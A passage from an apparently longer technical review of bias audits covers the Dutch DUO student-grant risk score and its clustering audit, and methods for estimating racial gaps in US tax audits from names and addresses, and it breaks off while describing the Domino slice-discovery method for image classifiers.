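R<sub>1</sub> is 1.2 for lower vocational education, 1.1 for upper vocational education, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R<sub>2</sub> comes from a table based on the student's age and distance from their parents. It is 120 for a student aged 15 to 18 who has the same postcode as their parents, and 5 for a student over 25 who lives more than 50 km away. R<sub>3</sub> adds up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending partly on how long they have lived away from home. DUO labelled scores from 60 to 79 "high risk" and scores of 80 or more "very high risk". Holstege and colleagues count both as high risk.

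The example student is 22, is in upper vocational education, lives 3 km from their parents and registered at a separate address at 18. R<sub>2</sub> is 65 and R<sub>3</sub> is 5. The table shows the student's score and how changing one attribute at a time affects it.

| Student | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Upper vocational, 3 km away | 1.1 × (65 + 5) = 77 | High |
| University, 3 km away | 0.8 × (65 + 5) = 56 | Medium |
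| Upper vocational, 12 km away | 1.1 × (30 + 5) = 38.5 | Low |

Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands give 160 combinations. Ignoring R<sub>3</sub>, 80 of them score 60 or more. Students who shared a postcode with their parents were high risk whatever their age and education, and students who lived more than 20 km away never were.

DUO staff then chose by hand which students on the scored list to investigate. Inspectors from an outside firm visited the students' homes, and DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

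In June 2023, journalists reported that these checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The education minister stopped the selection process at once, and DUO switched to random checks. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), the minister announced that DUO would reverse all fines and repayment demands resulting from the risk-based checks. The reversal affected about 10,000 students and would cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. The minister expected judges to exclude the evidence from the home visits because of how DUO had selected the students, and one court had already done so.

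In a second letter (Ministerie van OCW, *Studiefinanciering*, 2026), a later minister accepted that the state was liable for the damage. The state will offer €2,000 plus interest to students whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay, and €500 to about 12,000 others who had only a home visit. The scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did commit fraud, because the evidence against them is also unlawful. A state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services (Erasmus Magazine, *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

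### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) in 2021 as a way to find badly served users of recommendation systems. It needs a set of attributes for each person and the person's value on a chosen metric. In the Dutch audit, the metric is 1 for a high-risk student and 0 for any other, so a cluster's average is its high-risk rate. The algorithm works as follows:

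1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one with the largest standard deviation on the metric.
3. Divide it into two groups of people with similar attributes, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Keep the division if both groups reach a minimum size and at least one has an average on the metric no lower than the original cluster's. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
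5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Holstege and colleagues extended step 3 to categories such as type of education by adding the k-modes algorithm. It sets the centre of each cluster to the most common value of each attribute and assigns every person to the centre with the fewest mismatches. It repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

The condition on averages in step 4 never blocks a division. A cluster's average lies between the averages of its two parts, so one part's average is always at least as high. The order in step 2 did not matter in the Dutch audit, because the limit of 1,000 rounds was enough to try every cluster. If the software follows the published pseudocode, the risk scores therefore affected the clusters only through the choice of minimum size, and the rest was ordinary clustering by education, age and distance.

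### The audit of the 2014 data

Holstege and colleagues chose 2014 because it was the last year all types of students could receive the grant. They removed 34,050 of the 248,649 recipients because DUO had put them in an "unknown" risk category, for example when it did not know how far they lived from their parents. That left 214,599 recipients.

The metric measures how often DUO classified students as high risk. The actual outcome was available only for the 3,179 students whose cases DUO staff had reviewed. The gaps in this audit are therefore differences in treatment, and they do not show whether the score was less accurate for some students than for others.

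The researchers held back 20% of the students (42,920) for testing. They tried minimum cluster sizes of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 on the other 80%, and kept the size with the highest ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster variation in the metric. They treated all categories as unordered, so a student living 1.5 km from home counted as equally different from one at 3 km and one at 100 km.

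The search produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | All at university, mostly living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More often in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education and living close to their parents |

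The researchers then used Pearson's chi-squared test to compare each cluster with all the other held-out students. The test measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if both groups had the same rate of high-risk students. Overall, 19.7% of the held-out students were high risk. At that rate, cluster 3 would have had about 1,360 high-risk students among its 6,914 members, but it had about 3,420.

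| Cluster | High risk in cluster | High risk outside | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39% | 25.58% | −22.19 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 2 | 18.88% | 20.83% | −1.95 | 1.73 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 49.46% | 13.99% | 35.47 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |

### Estimating migration background from national totals

Nobody on the audit team knew any individual student's background. For each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance, however, the researchers had the share of students with a non-European background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. They estimated each cluster's share as a weighted average:

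share in cluster = Σ (n<sub>c</sub> × s<sub>c</sub>) / Σ n<sub>c</sub>

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of students with combination c, s<sub>c</sub> is the share of them with a non-European background, and the sums run over all the combinations in the cluster. If a cluster contained 600 students from a combination with a share of 50% and 400 from one with a share of 25%, the estimate would be (300 + 100) / 1,000, or 40%.

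This estimate does not depend on guessing each student's background, as an audit that infers ethnicity from names would, because all students with the same combination belong to the same cluster. The main source of error is that Statistics Netherlands, to protect privacy, rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

The share of students with a non-European background is four times as high in cluster 3 as in cluster 1, but cluster 3 is a poor stand-in for that group. Going by the rounded percentages, about 41,000 students had a non-European background. Only about 14,400 of them were in cluster 3, while about 20,900 were in cluster 2. In cluster 3, 59% of the students had a Dutch or European background.

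The clusters also understate the disparity. If students of every background were equally likely to be high risk within each cluster, the figures above would give a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of 1.5. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, the Dutch foundation that also developed the clustering tool, reports a ratio of 2.0 from a direct comparison. Its comparison group was students of Dutch origin only, which may explain a little of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between students in the same cluster, which averaging hides.

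The largest disparity arose after the scoring, when DUO staff selected students for home visits by hand. Algorithm Audit found that staff selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students already scored as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected for a check. The foundation found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and it noted that work instructions, such as one exempting student housing from visits, could produce the same effect. The clustering audit could not have detected this disparity, because its metric was the risk category, which students received before staff made their selection.

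### The 2019 replication and an error in its table

Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis on students from 2019. By then the grant was closed to new students at universities and in higher professional education, so most recipients were in vocational education. Excluding students with unknown risk left 38,976 of 50,233. With minimum cluster sizes between 1,000 and 5,000, the method found two clusters.

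The first cluster contained only students in higher professional education, all over 21. Of these, 17% were high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. The second cluster consisted almost entirely of vocational students, who were younger and lived closer to their parents. Of these, 46% were high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

The results table for the held-out students gives high-risk rates of 17.29% inside the first cluster and 46.34% outside it, but lists the difference as −22.19 points. The correct difference is −29.05 points. The printed number matches the difference for cluster 1 in the 2014 table, so it is probably a copying error. The correct gap is larger, and the conclusion does not change.

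The replication shows that the pattern persisted in a different student population. It is less useful as a second test of the method because DUO used the same scoring rule in both years.

### Simulations of false findings

The original HBAC paper did not explain in detail how to test whether clusters differ by more than chance. Holstege and colleagues combined held-out data with a Bonferroni correction because their simulations produced false differences when either was missing.

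Both safeguards somewhat reduce statistical power, even though the real differences in the simulations were large. The metric's expected value rose from −1 in the first of five clusters to 1 in the fifth, and individual values had a standard deviation of 1. The loss of power matters little for the 2014 student data, where a difference of roughly one point would be significant even after correcting for three tests, but it would matter much more to an auditor with a few hundred cases.

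Another problem arises when the metric is the model's prediction. Holstege and colleagues gave every artificial person a 50% chance of a positive outcome, regardless of their attributes, and trained a logistic regression to predict the outcome. The model fitted some of the noise, so its predictions varied with the attributes. Because the clusters differ in their attributes, their average predictions differed too. These differences were often significant in an ordinary t-test, even on held-out data.

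In one sense the t-test is right, because the model does give some clusters higher predictions. But an auditor may want to know whether the difference is larger than a model would produce if the outcome were unrelated to the attributes. A permutation test answers that question:

1. Shuffle the true outcomes at random among the people, which breaks any link with their attributes.
2. Train the model again and record the difference between the clusters.
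3. Repeat this many times, here 1,000.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled runs with a difference at least as large as the original one.

The permutation test avoided the t-test's frequent false findings. With accuracy as the metric, however, the t-test was also unlikely to report a false difference. The choice of test therefore matters most for metrics that use only predictions, such as the share of people a model flags.

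DUO's high-risk rate is a metric of that kind, but a permutation test would not have helped. The agency calculates its scores with a fixed rule rather than a trained model, so shuffling the outcomes would not change them.

### Why the tiny p-values say little about discrimination

Apart from the small adjustment R<sub>3</sub>, education, age and distance completely determine DUO's risk score, and the same three attributes define the clusters. A cluster's high-risk rate is therefore essentially the share of its members who have one of the 80 high-scoring combinations. The null hypothesis of the chi-squared test, that DUO classified students inside and outside a cluster as high risk at the same rate, would be true only by coincidence.

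Any rule that treats students differently based on these attributes would probably fail the same test, even one that predicted fraud perfectly and had no connection with migration background. Sample splitting and Bonferroni correction do not help here, because they guard against chance differences, and these differences are real consequences of the scoring table.

The p-values add little here, as cluster 2 shows. Its high-risk rate was only two percentage points below that of the other students, yet the p-value was less than two in a million. Cluster 2 has an effect size of about 0.05 and cluster 3 about 0.82 on the scale used by Slice Finder, where the threshold for a finding was 0.4, yet both differences are highly significant. The data also cover every scored recipient in 2014, so an auditor who wants to know how DUO treated that year's students can count them without a significance test.

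The estimated shares of 10%, 17% and 41% are much better evidence of unequal impact because they could have come out differently. If vocational students who lived near their parents had the same backgrounds as other students, cluster 3 would still have been high risk, but it would not have contained an unusual share of any migrant group. However, this evidence comes from the national statistics, and the clusters only determined how to add them up.

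Matching the clusters to national statistics is also an easy test of the method. The model used only three attributes, so an auditor could have seen from the scoring table that vocational students living near home received the highest scores. Those students were also more likely to have a non-European background, so almost any division that separated them from university students living far away would have shown the same pattern. A harder test would use a model with dozens of attributes, where nobody can tell which ones matter just by reading the scoring rules. Running the method on rules known to treat protected groups equally would also show how often it raises false alarms.

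The clusters also don't show which attribute caused the disparity. The score was higher for younger students, but students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background, so the age criterion on its own probably reduced the disparity. Cluster 3 doesn't show this effect because both the youngest and the oldest students were overrepresented in it. Algorithm Audit used the national totals for each attribute to trace the bias mainly to education and distance.

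European law allows a neutral rule to affect groups unequally if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so a proven difference in impact does not settle whether the rule is lawful. The evidence on whether the unequal effect was justified came from random checks that DUO carried out in 2014 and 2017. According to the Ministerie van OCW, these showed that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students at universities and in higher professional education. The random checks were too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

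### The authors' reply: a starting point for human assessment

Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination. They present it as a starting point for experts, who must assess the flagged differences in light of the relevant law. OECD's *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes a similar process in which statistics identify a disparity and a panel with varied expertise judges whether it is unfair. The panel need not confirm what the tool flags. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) reports that six experts reviewed the tool's results for a model that detects disinformation on Twitter and concluded that the risk of proxy discrimination was low.

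This reply is reasonable, but the experts need information that the tool does not supply. A panel that saw only the Dutch clusters would have learned that DUO gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. To find a link with migration background, its members would have had to suspect one and ask Statistics Netherlands for the totals. The clusters can make such a request easier, because a statistics office can release the make-up of three large groups without revealing anyone's origin. In a country where no office records migration background, the panel would have to judge the cluster without knowing the backgrounds of the students in it.

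## US tax audits: estimating a racial gap from names and addresses

In the Dutch case, a statistics office knew where students' families came from even though the grant agency did not. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not record taxpayers' race, so a researcher who wants to compare audits of Black taxpayers with audits of everyone else has to infer who belongs to each group.

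*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The two figures come from two ways of combining audit records with inferred race, and are not the ends of a confidence interval. The true ratio lies between them if two conditions hold. As in the Dutch case, the gap is in treatment rather than accuracy.

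The team had 148.3 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited 780,627, or 0.53%. It also had 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random for unusually thorough research audits. Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds* reports that the researchers wanted to improve the audit process with machine learning and to know whether it was racially biased.

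### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard way to infer race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health care disparities, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. It combines two proxies, surname and place of residence:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ<sub>k</sub> [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

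Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of members of group r who live in area g. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a country has 40 million Black residents and 280 million others. A woman has a surname whose bearers are 30% Black, and she lives in an area with 600 Black residents and 400 others. The area contains 15 of every million Black people in the country and 1.43 of every million others. Multiplying the surname percentages by these rates gives 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 for Black and 0.70 × 1.43 = 1.0 for other, so the probability that she is Black is 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. This is higher than the 30% for her surname or the 60% for her area because both are above the Black share of the national population, 12.5%, so each makes it more likely that she is Black.

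Elzayn and colleagues used an extended version that also uses first names. If 2 in 1,000 Black people and 4 in 1,000 others share the woman's first name, the products become 9 and 4, and the probability falls to 69%. The team took surname data from the 2010 census, first-name data from mortgage applications and area data from a census survey, where a typical area has 600 to 3,000 people. They had all three proxies for 73% of returns and used whichever were available for the rest.

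The formula assumes that surname, first name and address are independent among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The probabilities can still be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people given a 30% probability of being Black are Black. The average probability across all returns was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population in 2014.

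### Choosing the likeliest race or weighting by probability

The simplest way to use the probabilities is the thresholded estimator, which assigns people to a group when their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and then compares the groups. The weighted estimator instead counts everyone in both groups. A taxpayer with a 69% probability of being Black counts as 0.69 of a Black taxpayer and 0.31 of a non-Black taxpayer.

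Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender and two neighbourhoods of 100 people to show how large the errors from thresholds can be. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B, and the numbers are reversed in the poor one. A 50% threshold assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B.

| Lending policy | True gap (A minus B) | Thresholded | Weighted |
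|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich: approves 70% of A and 80% of B. Poor: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

Under the first policy, the threshold classifies the 30 approved members of B as A and the 30 rejected members of A as B, so its errors are correlated with the outcome. The weighted estimator is exactly right because neighbours receive the same decision whatever their group. Under the second policy, neighbours from different groups have different chances of approval, so the weighted estimator is wrong too.

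Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. The researchers inferred race from location alone. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%. The 50% threshold was more accurate only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other, which may not happen in other data.

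The US consumer finance regulator had already used BISG to support a case against a car lender. The case ended in a $98 million payment, and critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities.

### The bias of the weighted estimator

Let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, Y be 1 if the IRS audits the return and 0 if not, and b be the calibrated probability that the taxpayer is Black. Let p be the Black share of all taxpayers, which equals the average of b.

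The true audit rate of Black taxpayers is E[BY] / p, and the weighted estimate of it approaches E[bY] / p in a large sample. The two differ only if B and b give different averages when multiplied by Y. Among taxpayers with the same b,

E[BY | b] = b × E[Y | b] + Cov(B, Y | b)

This is the definition of covariance, which is positive when Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same b. Averaging over all values of b gives

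E[BY] = E[bY] + C, where C = E[Cov(B, Y | b)]

The weighted estimate for Black taxpayers is therefore too low by C / p. The same steps show that the estimate for everyone else is too high by C / (1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

weighted gap = true gap − C / [p(1 − p)]

The formula holds for the second lending policy, with group A in place of Black taxpayers. In each neighbourhood, the covariance is the product of the two groups' shares and the difference in their approval rates, 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Since p is 0.5, the error is 0.021 / 0.25, or 8.4 points, so the estimated gap is 18.4 points when the true gap is 10.

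The bias disappears if race is unrelated to the outcome once the proxies are known. This would be true if the IRS selected returns using an algorithm that looked only at names and addresses. The IRS does not use race to select returns, but it does use information that differs by race among people with similar names and neighbours. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black Americans are less likely to be married, and that unmarried people who claim tax benefits for children may face a higher risk of audit. They therefore expected C to be positive and the weighted estimate to be too low.

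### When two estimates bracket the true gap

Their other estimator is a regression. It fits a straight line to audit rates at different values of b and reads the line at b = 1 and b = 0. The slope is the estimated gap, and its error has a different source:

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(b, Y | B)] / Var(b)

This covariance is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b are audited more often. That could happen because neighbourhoods with more Black residents tend to be poorer and the IRS audits some low-income groups heavily. Part of the racial gap estimated from the line is then due to income rather than race.

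If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the order reverses. If they have opposite signs, both estimates are too high or both are too low. The table illustrates this with two neighbourhoods of 1,000 taxpayers, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black.

| | Both covariances positive | Opposite signs |
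|---|---|---|
| Audit rates in the 80% Black area (Black, others) | 5%, 3% | 5%, 1% |
| Audit rates in the 20% Black area (Black, others) | 4%, 2% | 7%, 3% |
| Weighted gap | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| True gap | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Regression gap | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |

In the last column, a researcher who assumed that the true gap lies between the two estimates would put it at 0.2 to 0.7 points, when it is 2.8 points.

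This cannot be detected from the estimates alone. The weighted gap always equals the regression gap multiplied by Var(b) / [p(1 − p)], a fraction that depends only on how well the proxies separate the groups. The fraction is 0.36 in both columns and about 0.60 in the tax data. The two estimates therefore always have the same sign, so their agreement on the direction of a gap is not independent confirmation.

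### The estimated audit rates

Many of the audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit the IRS pays to working people with low and middle incomes. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014.

| Taxpayers | Estimator | Black | Others | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Weighted | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All | Regression | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
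| EITC claimants | Weighted | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants | Regression | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 | 4.4 |
| Non-claimants | Weighted | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Non-claimants | Regression | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.18 | 1.6 |

With so many returns, chance variation in who was audited adds little uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted gap is 0.81 to 0.82 points, widening to 0.73 to 0.91 after allowing for sampling error in the name and address data. The method of inferring race affects the estimates more. Across five variations, including one that used only addresses, the weighted gap ranged from 0.70 to 1.02 points and the regression gap from 1.27 to 1.74. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

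### The check against North Carolina voters

To test whether the covariances were positive, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on people whose race and audit status were both known. North Carolina asks voters for their race when they register and makes the records public. Treasury staff matched names and addresses to link about 2.5 million voters, or 47% of the state's taxpayers, to their tax records.

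Both covariances were clearly above zero, for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants. After adjusting the probabilities to fit the matched sample, the team calculated from the covariances that the weighted estimate for that sample would be about 0.5 points and the regression estimate about 1.1 points. The actual gap was 0.84 points, between the two estimates. When the team reweighted the sample to resemble the country, the actual gap rose to 1.28 points, near the top of the national range.

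The check did not support the upper bound for people who did not claim the EITC. Their regression covariance was indistinguishable from zero, and their actual gap in North Carolina, 0.20 points, was slightly larger than the national regression estimate of 0.18. The upper bound is also doubtful for married couples who claim the EITC jointly and for people with high incomes. Two estimates that bracket the gap for a whole population may not bracket it for every subgroup.

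Voters who match on name and address may also differ from other taxpayers in ways that reweighting misses. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the test in six more states and found similar covariances, but match rates were lower there, and all seven states are in the South. They also cite a working paper that independently found the disparity in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments.

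### How the audit-selection algorithm contributed

In the team's preferred breakdown, about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more. Another 70% to 73% comes from racial differences in audit rates among claimants, though this share ranges from 32% to 83% in other reasonable breakdowns.

A program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audits. It scores returns automatically, without using race, to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to. To see whether this purpose contributed to the racial gap, the team needed to know what audits of other returns would have found. They could learn this from random research audits but not from ordinary ones, which reveal errors only on returns the IRS chooses to examine.

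The team simulated four rules for selecting 1.45% of the EITC claimants in the random sample, matching the actual audit rate. Two rank returns by the true amounts, which the IRS could not know in advance. The other two use a random forest trained on roughly the same information the IRS has.

| Returns selected for audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 2.99% | 1.04% |
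| Largest credit overclaims, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest credit overclaims, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underpayment, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underpayment, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total unpaid tax reverses the gap. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. By the weighted estimate, 27% of Black claimants made this error, compared with 16% of others. The team suggests that the difference arises partly because the rules suit married parents better, since an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they help to support.

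Prediction errors seem to add to the gap. Selecting the largest true overclaims would produce a gap of 1.1 points, while selecting the largest predicted ones produces about 1.8. One likely source is the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships. They lack the father's name for 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to his claim. The evidence on the agency's own model is less direct because its details are confidential.

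Predicting total underpayment instead would also make audits more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. At the same audit rate, audits selected this way would cost $134 million a year instead of $13 million, but they would detect $4.1 billion in unpaid tax instead of $2.3 billion.

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the disparities. Elzayn and colleagues cite the letter as saying that the agency planned to study whether it could audit more business income by mail, which would be cheaper. They add that Congress sets the rules for claiming children but does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits.

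### Why proxies alone leave a range

The estimates of the gap depend on assumptions that proxy data cannot establish, however many returns a researcher has. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove this for the case where one dataset contains decisions and proxies, another contains race and proxies, and individuals cannot be linked across the two.

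Suppose 1,000 people share a surname and live in the same area, and that 600 of them are Black and 200 are audited. The data do not show how many of the audited people are Black. If all 200 are, the audit rates are 33% for Black people and zero for others. If none are, the rates are zero and 50%. The gap could therefore be anything from −50 to +33 percentage points.

If a share u of the people with given proxies are Black and a share v are audited, the share who are both lies between max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v). Averaging these limits over all combinations of proxies gives the narrowest range for the gap that the data alone can justify. The range shrinks to a single value only if, for almost every combination, the proxies determine either a person's race or whether they are audited. Kallus and colleagues prove similar results for gaps in error rates, such as the share of creditworthy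 applicants whom a lender rejects.

The US tax data are far from meeting the condition for certainty, which the Dutch grants almost met because education, age and distance nearly determined each student's risk category. Elzayn and colleagues report audit rates for 20 bands of b. If those bands are treated as the only proxy, the limits on the gap run from about −0.5 to +4.3 points. Assuming that both covariances are positive narrows the range to between 0.81 and 1.35 points. The direction of the result and nearly all its precision therefore depend on this assumption, which the team could test only on voters.

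Better proxies also narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgage lending, where the proxies were location and income, and much narrower ones for doses of the drug warfarin, where genetic data predicted race very well.

### Surname as an instrument

Another way to get a single estimate is to replace the assumption behind weighting with a more plausible one. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) proposes Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). This method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics. Economists would call surname an instrument because it carries information about race and is assumed to meet this condition.

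Suppose that in one area, 80% of people with surname S and 10% of people with surname T are Black, and that the IRS audits 4.2% of the first group and 1.4% of the second. If x is the audit rate for Black residents and y the rate for others, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 4.2

0.1x + 0.9y = 1.4

The only solution is x = 5 and y = 1, a gap of 4 points. With equal numbers of people for each surname, the weighted estimator would give a gap of only 2 points.

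This is the regression estimator applied within a single area. It compares neighbours, so differences between rich and poor areas no longer distort the result. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknowns, and because of chance variation no solution fits them all. An ordinary regression can then produce impossible answers. In the tax study, one regression estimate of the share of Black claimants with the largest amounts of hidden business income was −0.01%.

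BIRDiE avoids this with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. For large datasets, the fitting works as follows:

1. Start with each person's BISG probabilities.
2. Use them as weights to estimate the outcome rates for each race.
3. Update each person's probabilities in light of that person's own outcome.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The model can estimate separate rates for each area, one set of rates for all areas, or a compromise in which the estimates for areas with few people also use data from the other areas.

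McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party. The share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The most popular existing estimator gave a gap of 24.1 points, while BIRDiE, using the same probabilities, gave 48.5. BIRDiE's error was about 80% smaller, but its estimate was still 6 points too low.

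The assumption fails if decision-makers react to names, as when an employer rejects applicants with foreign-sounding surnames. Weighting may then be better, provided the proxies include everything the employer saw. The assumption also fails when a broad racial category combines groups with different surnames and different outcomes, such as Americans of Indian and Vietnamese descent. For tax audits, the assumption seems more plausible than the one behind weighting, but surnames could still be related to family structure among people of the same race.

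### Inferred race in regression audits

Regulators and companies often want to know whether a racial gap remains after accounting for legitimate factors such as driving record. They usually run a regression with race as an explanatory variable, and when race is missing, they may use each person's inferred race as if it were the real one. Xin and colleagues examine this practice because insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have begun to consider tests based on inferred race.

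They show that the coefficient for each inferred group is a mixture of the true effects. In the simplest case, with no other variables and errors unrelated to the outcome, the expected coefficient for inferred group k is

Σ<sub>j</sub> P(true group is j | inferred group is k) × β<sub>j</sub>

where β<sub>j</sub> is the true average outcome of group j.

In the tax study, inferring race with a 50% threshold was right for 87% of the matched North Carolina taxpayers. But only 65% of those labelled Black were Black, as were about 8% of those labelled otherwise. The regression would therefore estimate a true gap of 10 points as 6.5 − 0.8, or 5.7 points, missing more than two-fifths of it.

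This mixing always makes the estimated gap smaller, whereas Chen and colleagues found that thresholds exaggerated the gaps in mortgage lending. The results differ because errors in inferred race are often related to the outcome. A Black person in a mostly white, prosperous area is more likely to be mislabelled and also more likely to get a loan. Xin and colleagues found errors of this kind when they linked North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The errors varied with each area's racial make-up and prosperity, and were still related to premiums after the regression accounted for other factors. The estimated gaps could therefore be too small or too large, and adding control variables did not reliably correct them.

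### What a small labelled sample adds

Researchers can check and correct the probabilities using a sample in which race is recorded. In North Carolina, people whose probability of being Black was 10 points higher were only about 8 points more likely to be Black. Elzayn and colleagues used this relationship to adjust the probabilities for the whole country, which changed one estimate of the gap from 0.81 to 0.77 points and the other from 1.34 to 1.62 points.

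If the sample also contains outcomes, researchers can use it to check the signs of the two covariances, which determine whether the weighted and regression estimates bracket the true gap. This requires less of the sample than estimating the gap from it directly. Among the matched voters, the estimated gap was 0.84 points before reweighting and 1.28 after, so its size depended heavily on who was in the sample, but both covariances were positive before and after reweighting.

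A random sample of taxpayers with recorded race would measure the national gap directly, without assumptions about names or neighbourhoods. If the true audit rates were 1.24% and 0.43%, a sample of about 12,600 would detect the difference 80% of the time. With about 58,000, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be as narrow as the range between the two estimates that Elzayn and colleagues made from 148 million returns.

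## Domino: finding groups of images with systematic errors

Unlike the researchers who studied US tax audits, an auditor of an image classifier may not know which groups to compare. The data may consist only of images, their true labels and the model's predictions. For example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays learned to rely on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, but the difference in performance stays hidden if nobody has recorded which X-rays show one.

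*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a slice discovery method for such data. Earlier methods also clustered embeddings, but Domino was the first to describe each group in words. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* demonstrates the method on a standard classifier used to find cars among 50,000 photos. The classifier made 155 errors, and looking through them by hand was slow and revealed little. Domino produced groups such as racing cars, vintage trucks, police vehicles and photos taken inside cars, as well as a group whose photos seemed to have nothing in common.

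### How Domino forms and describes groups

Domino needs labelled images that were not part of the model's training data, and the model's predictions for them. It does not need access to the model's internal workings. It proceeds as follows:

1. Convert each image into an embedding with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP also embeds text, so a photo of a racing car lies close to the words "racing car".
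2. If the embedding is long, shorten it to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. Fit 25 clusters to the embeddings, true labels and predictions together.
4. Return the clusters in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.
5. Average the embeddings in each returned cluster, subtract the average for its most common class, and choose the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

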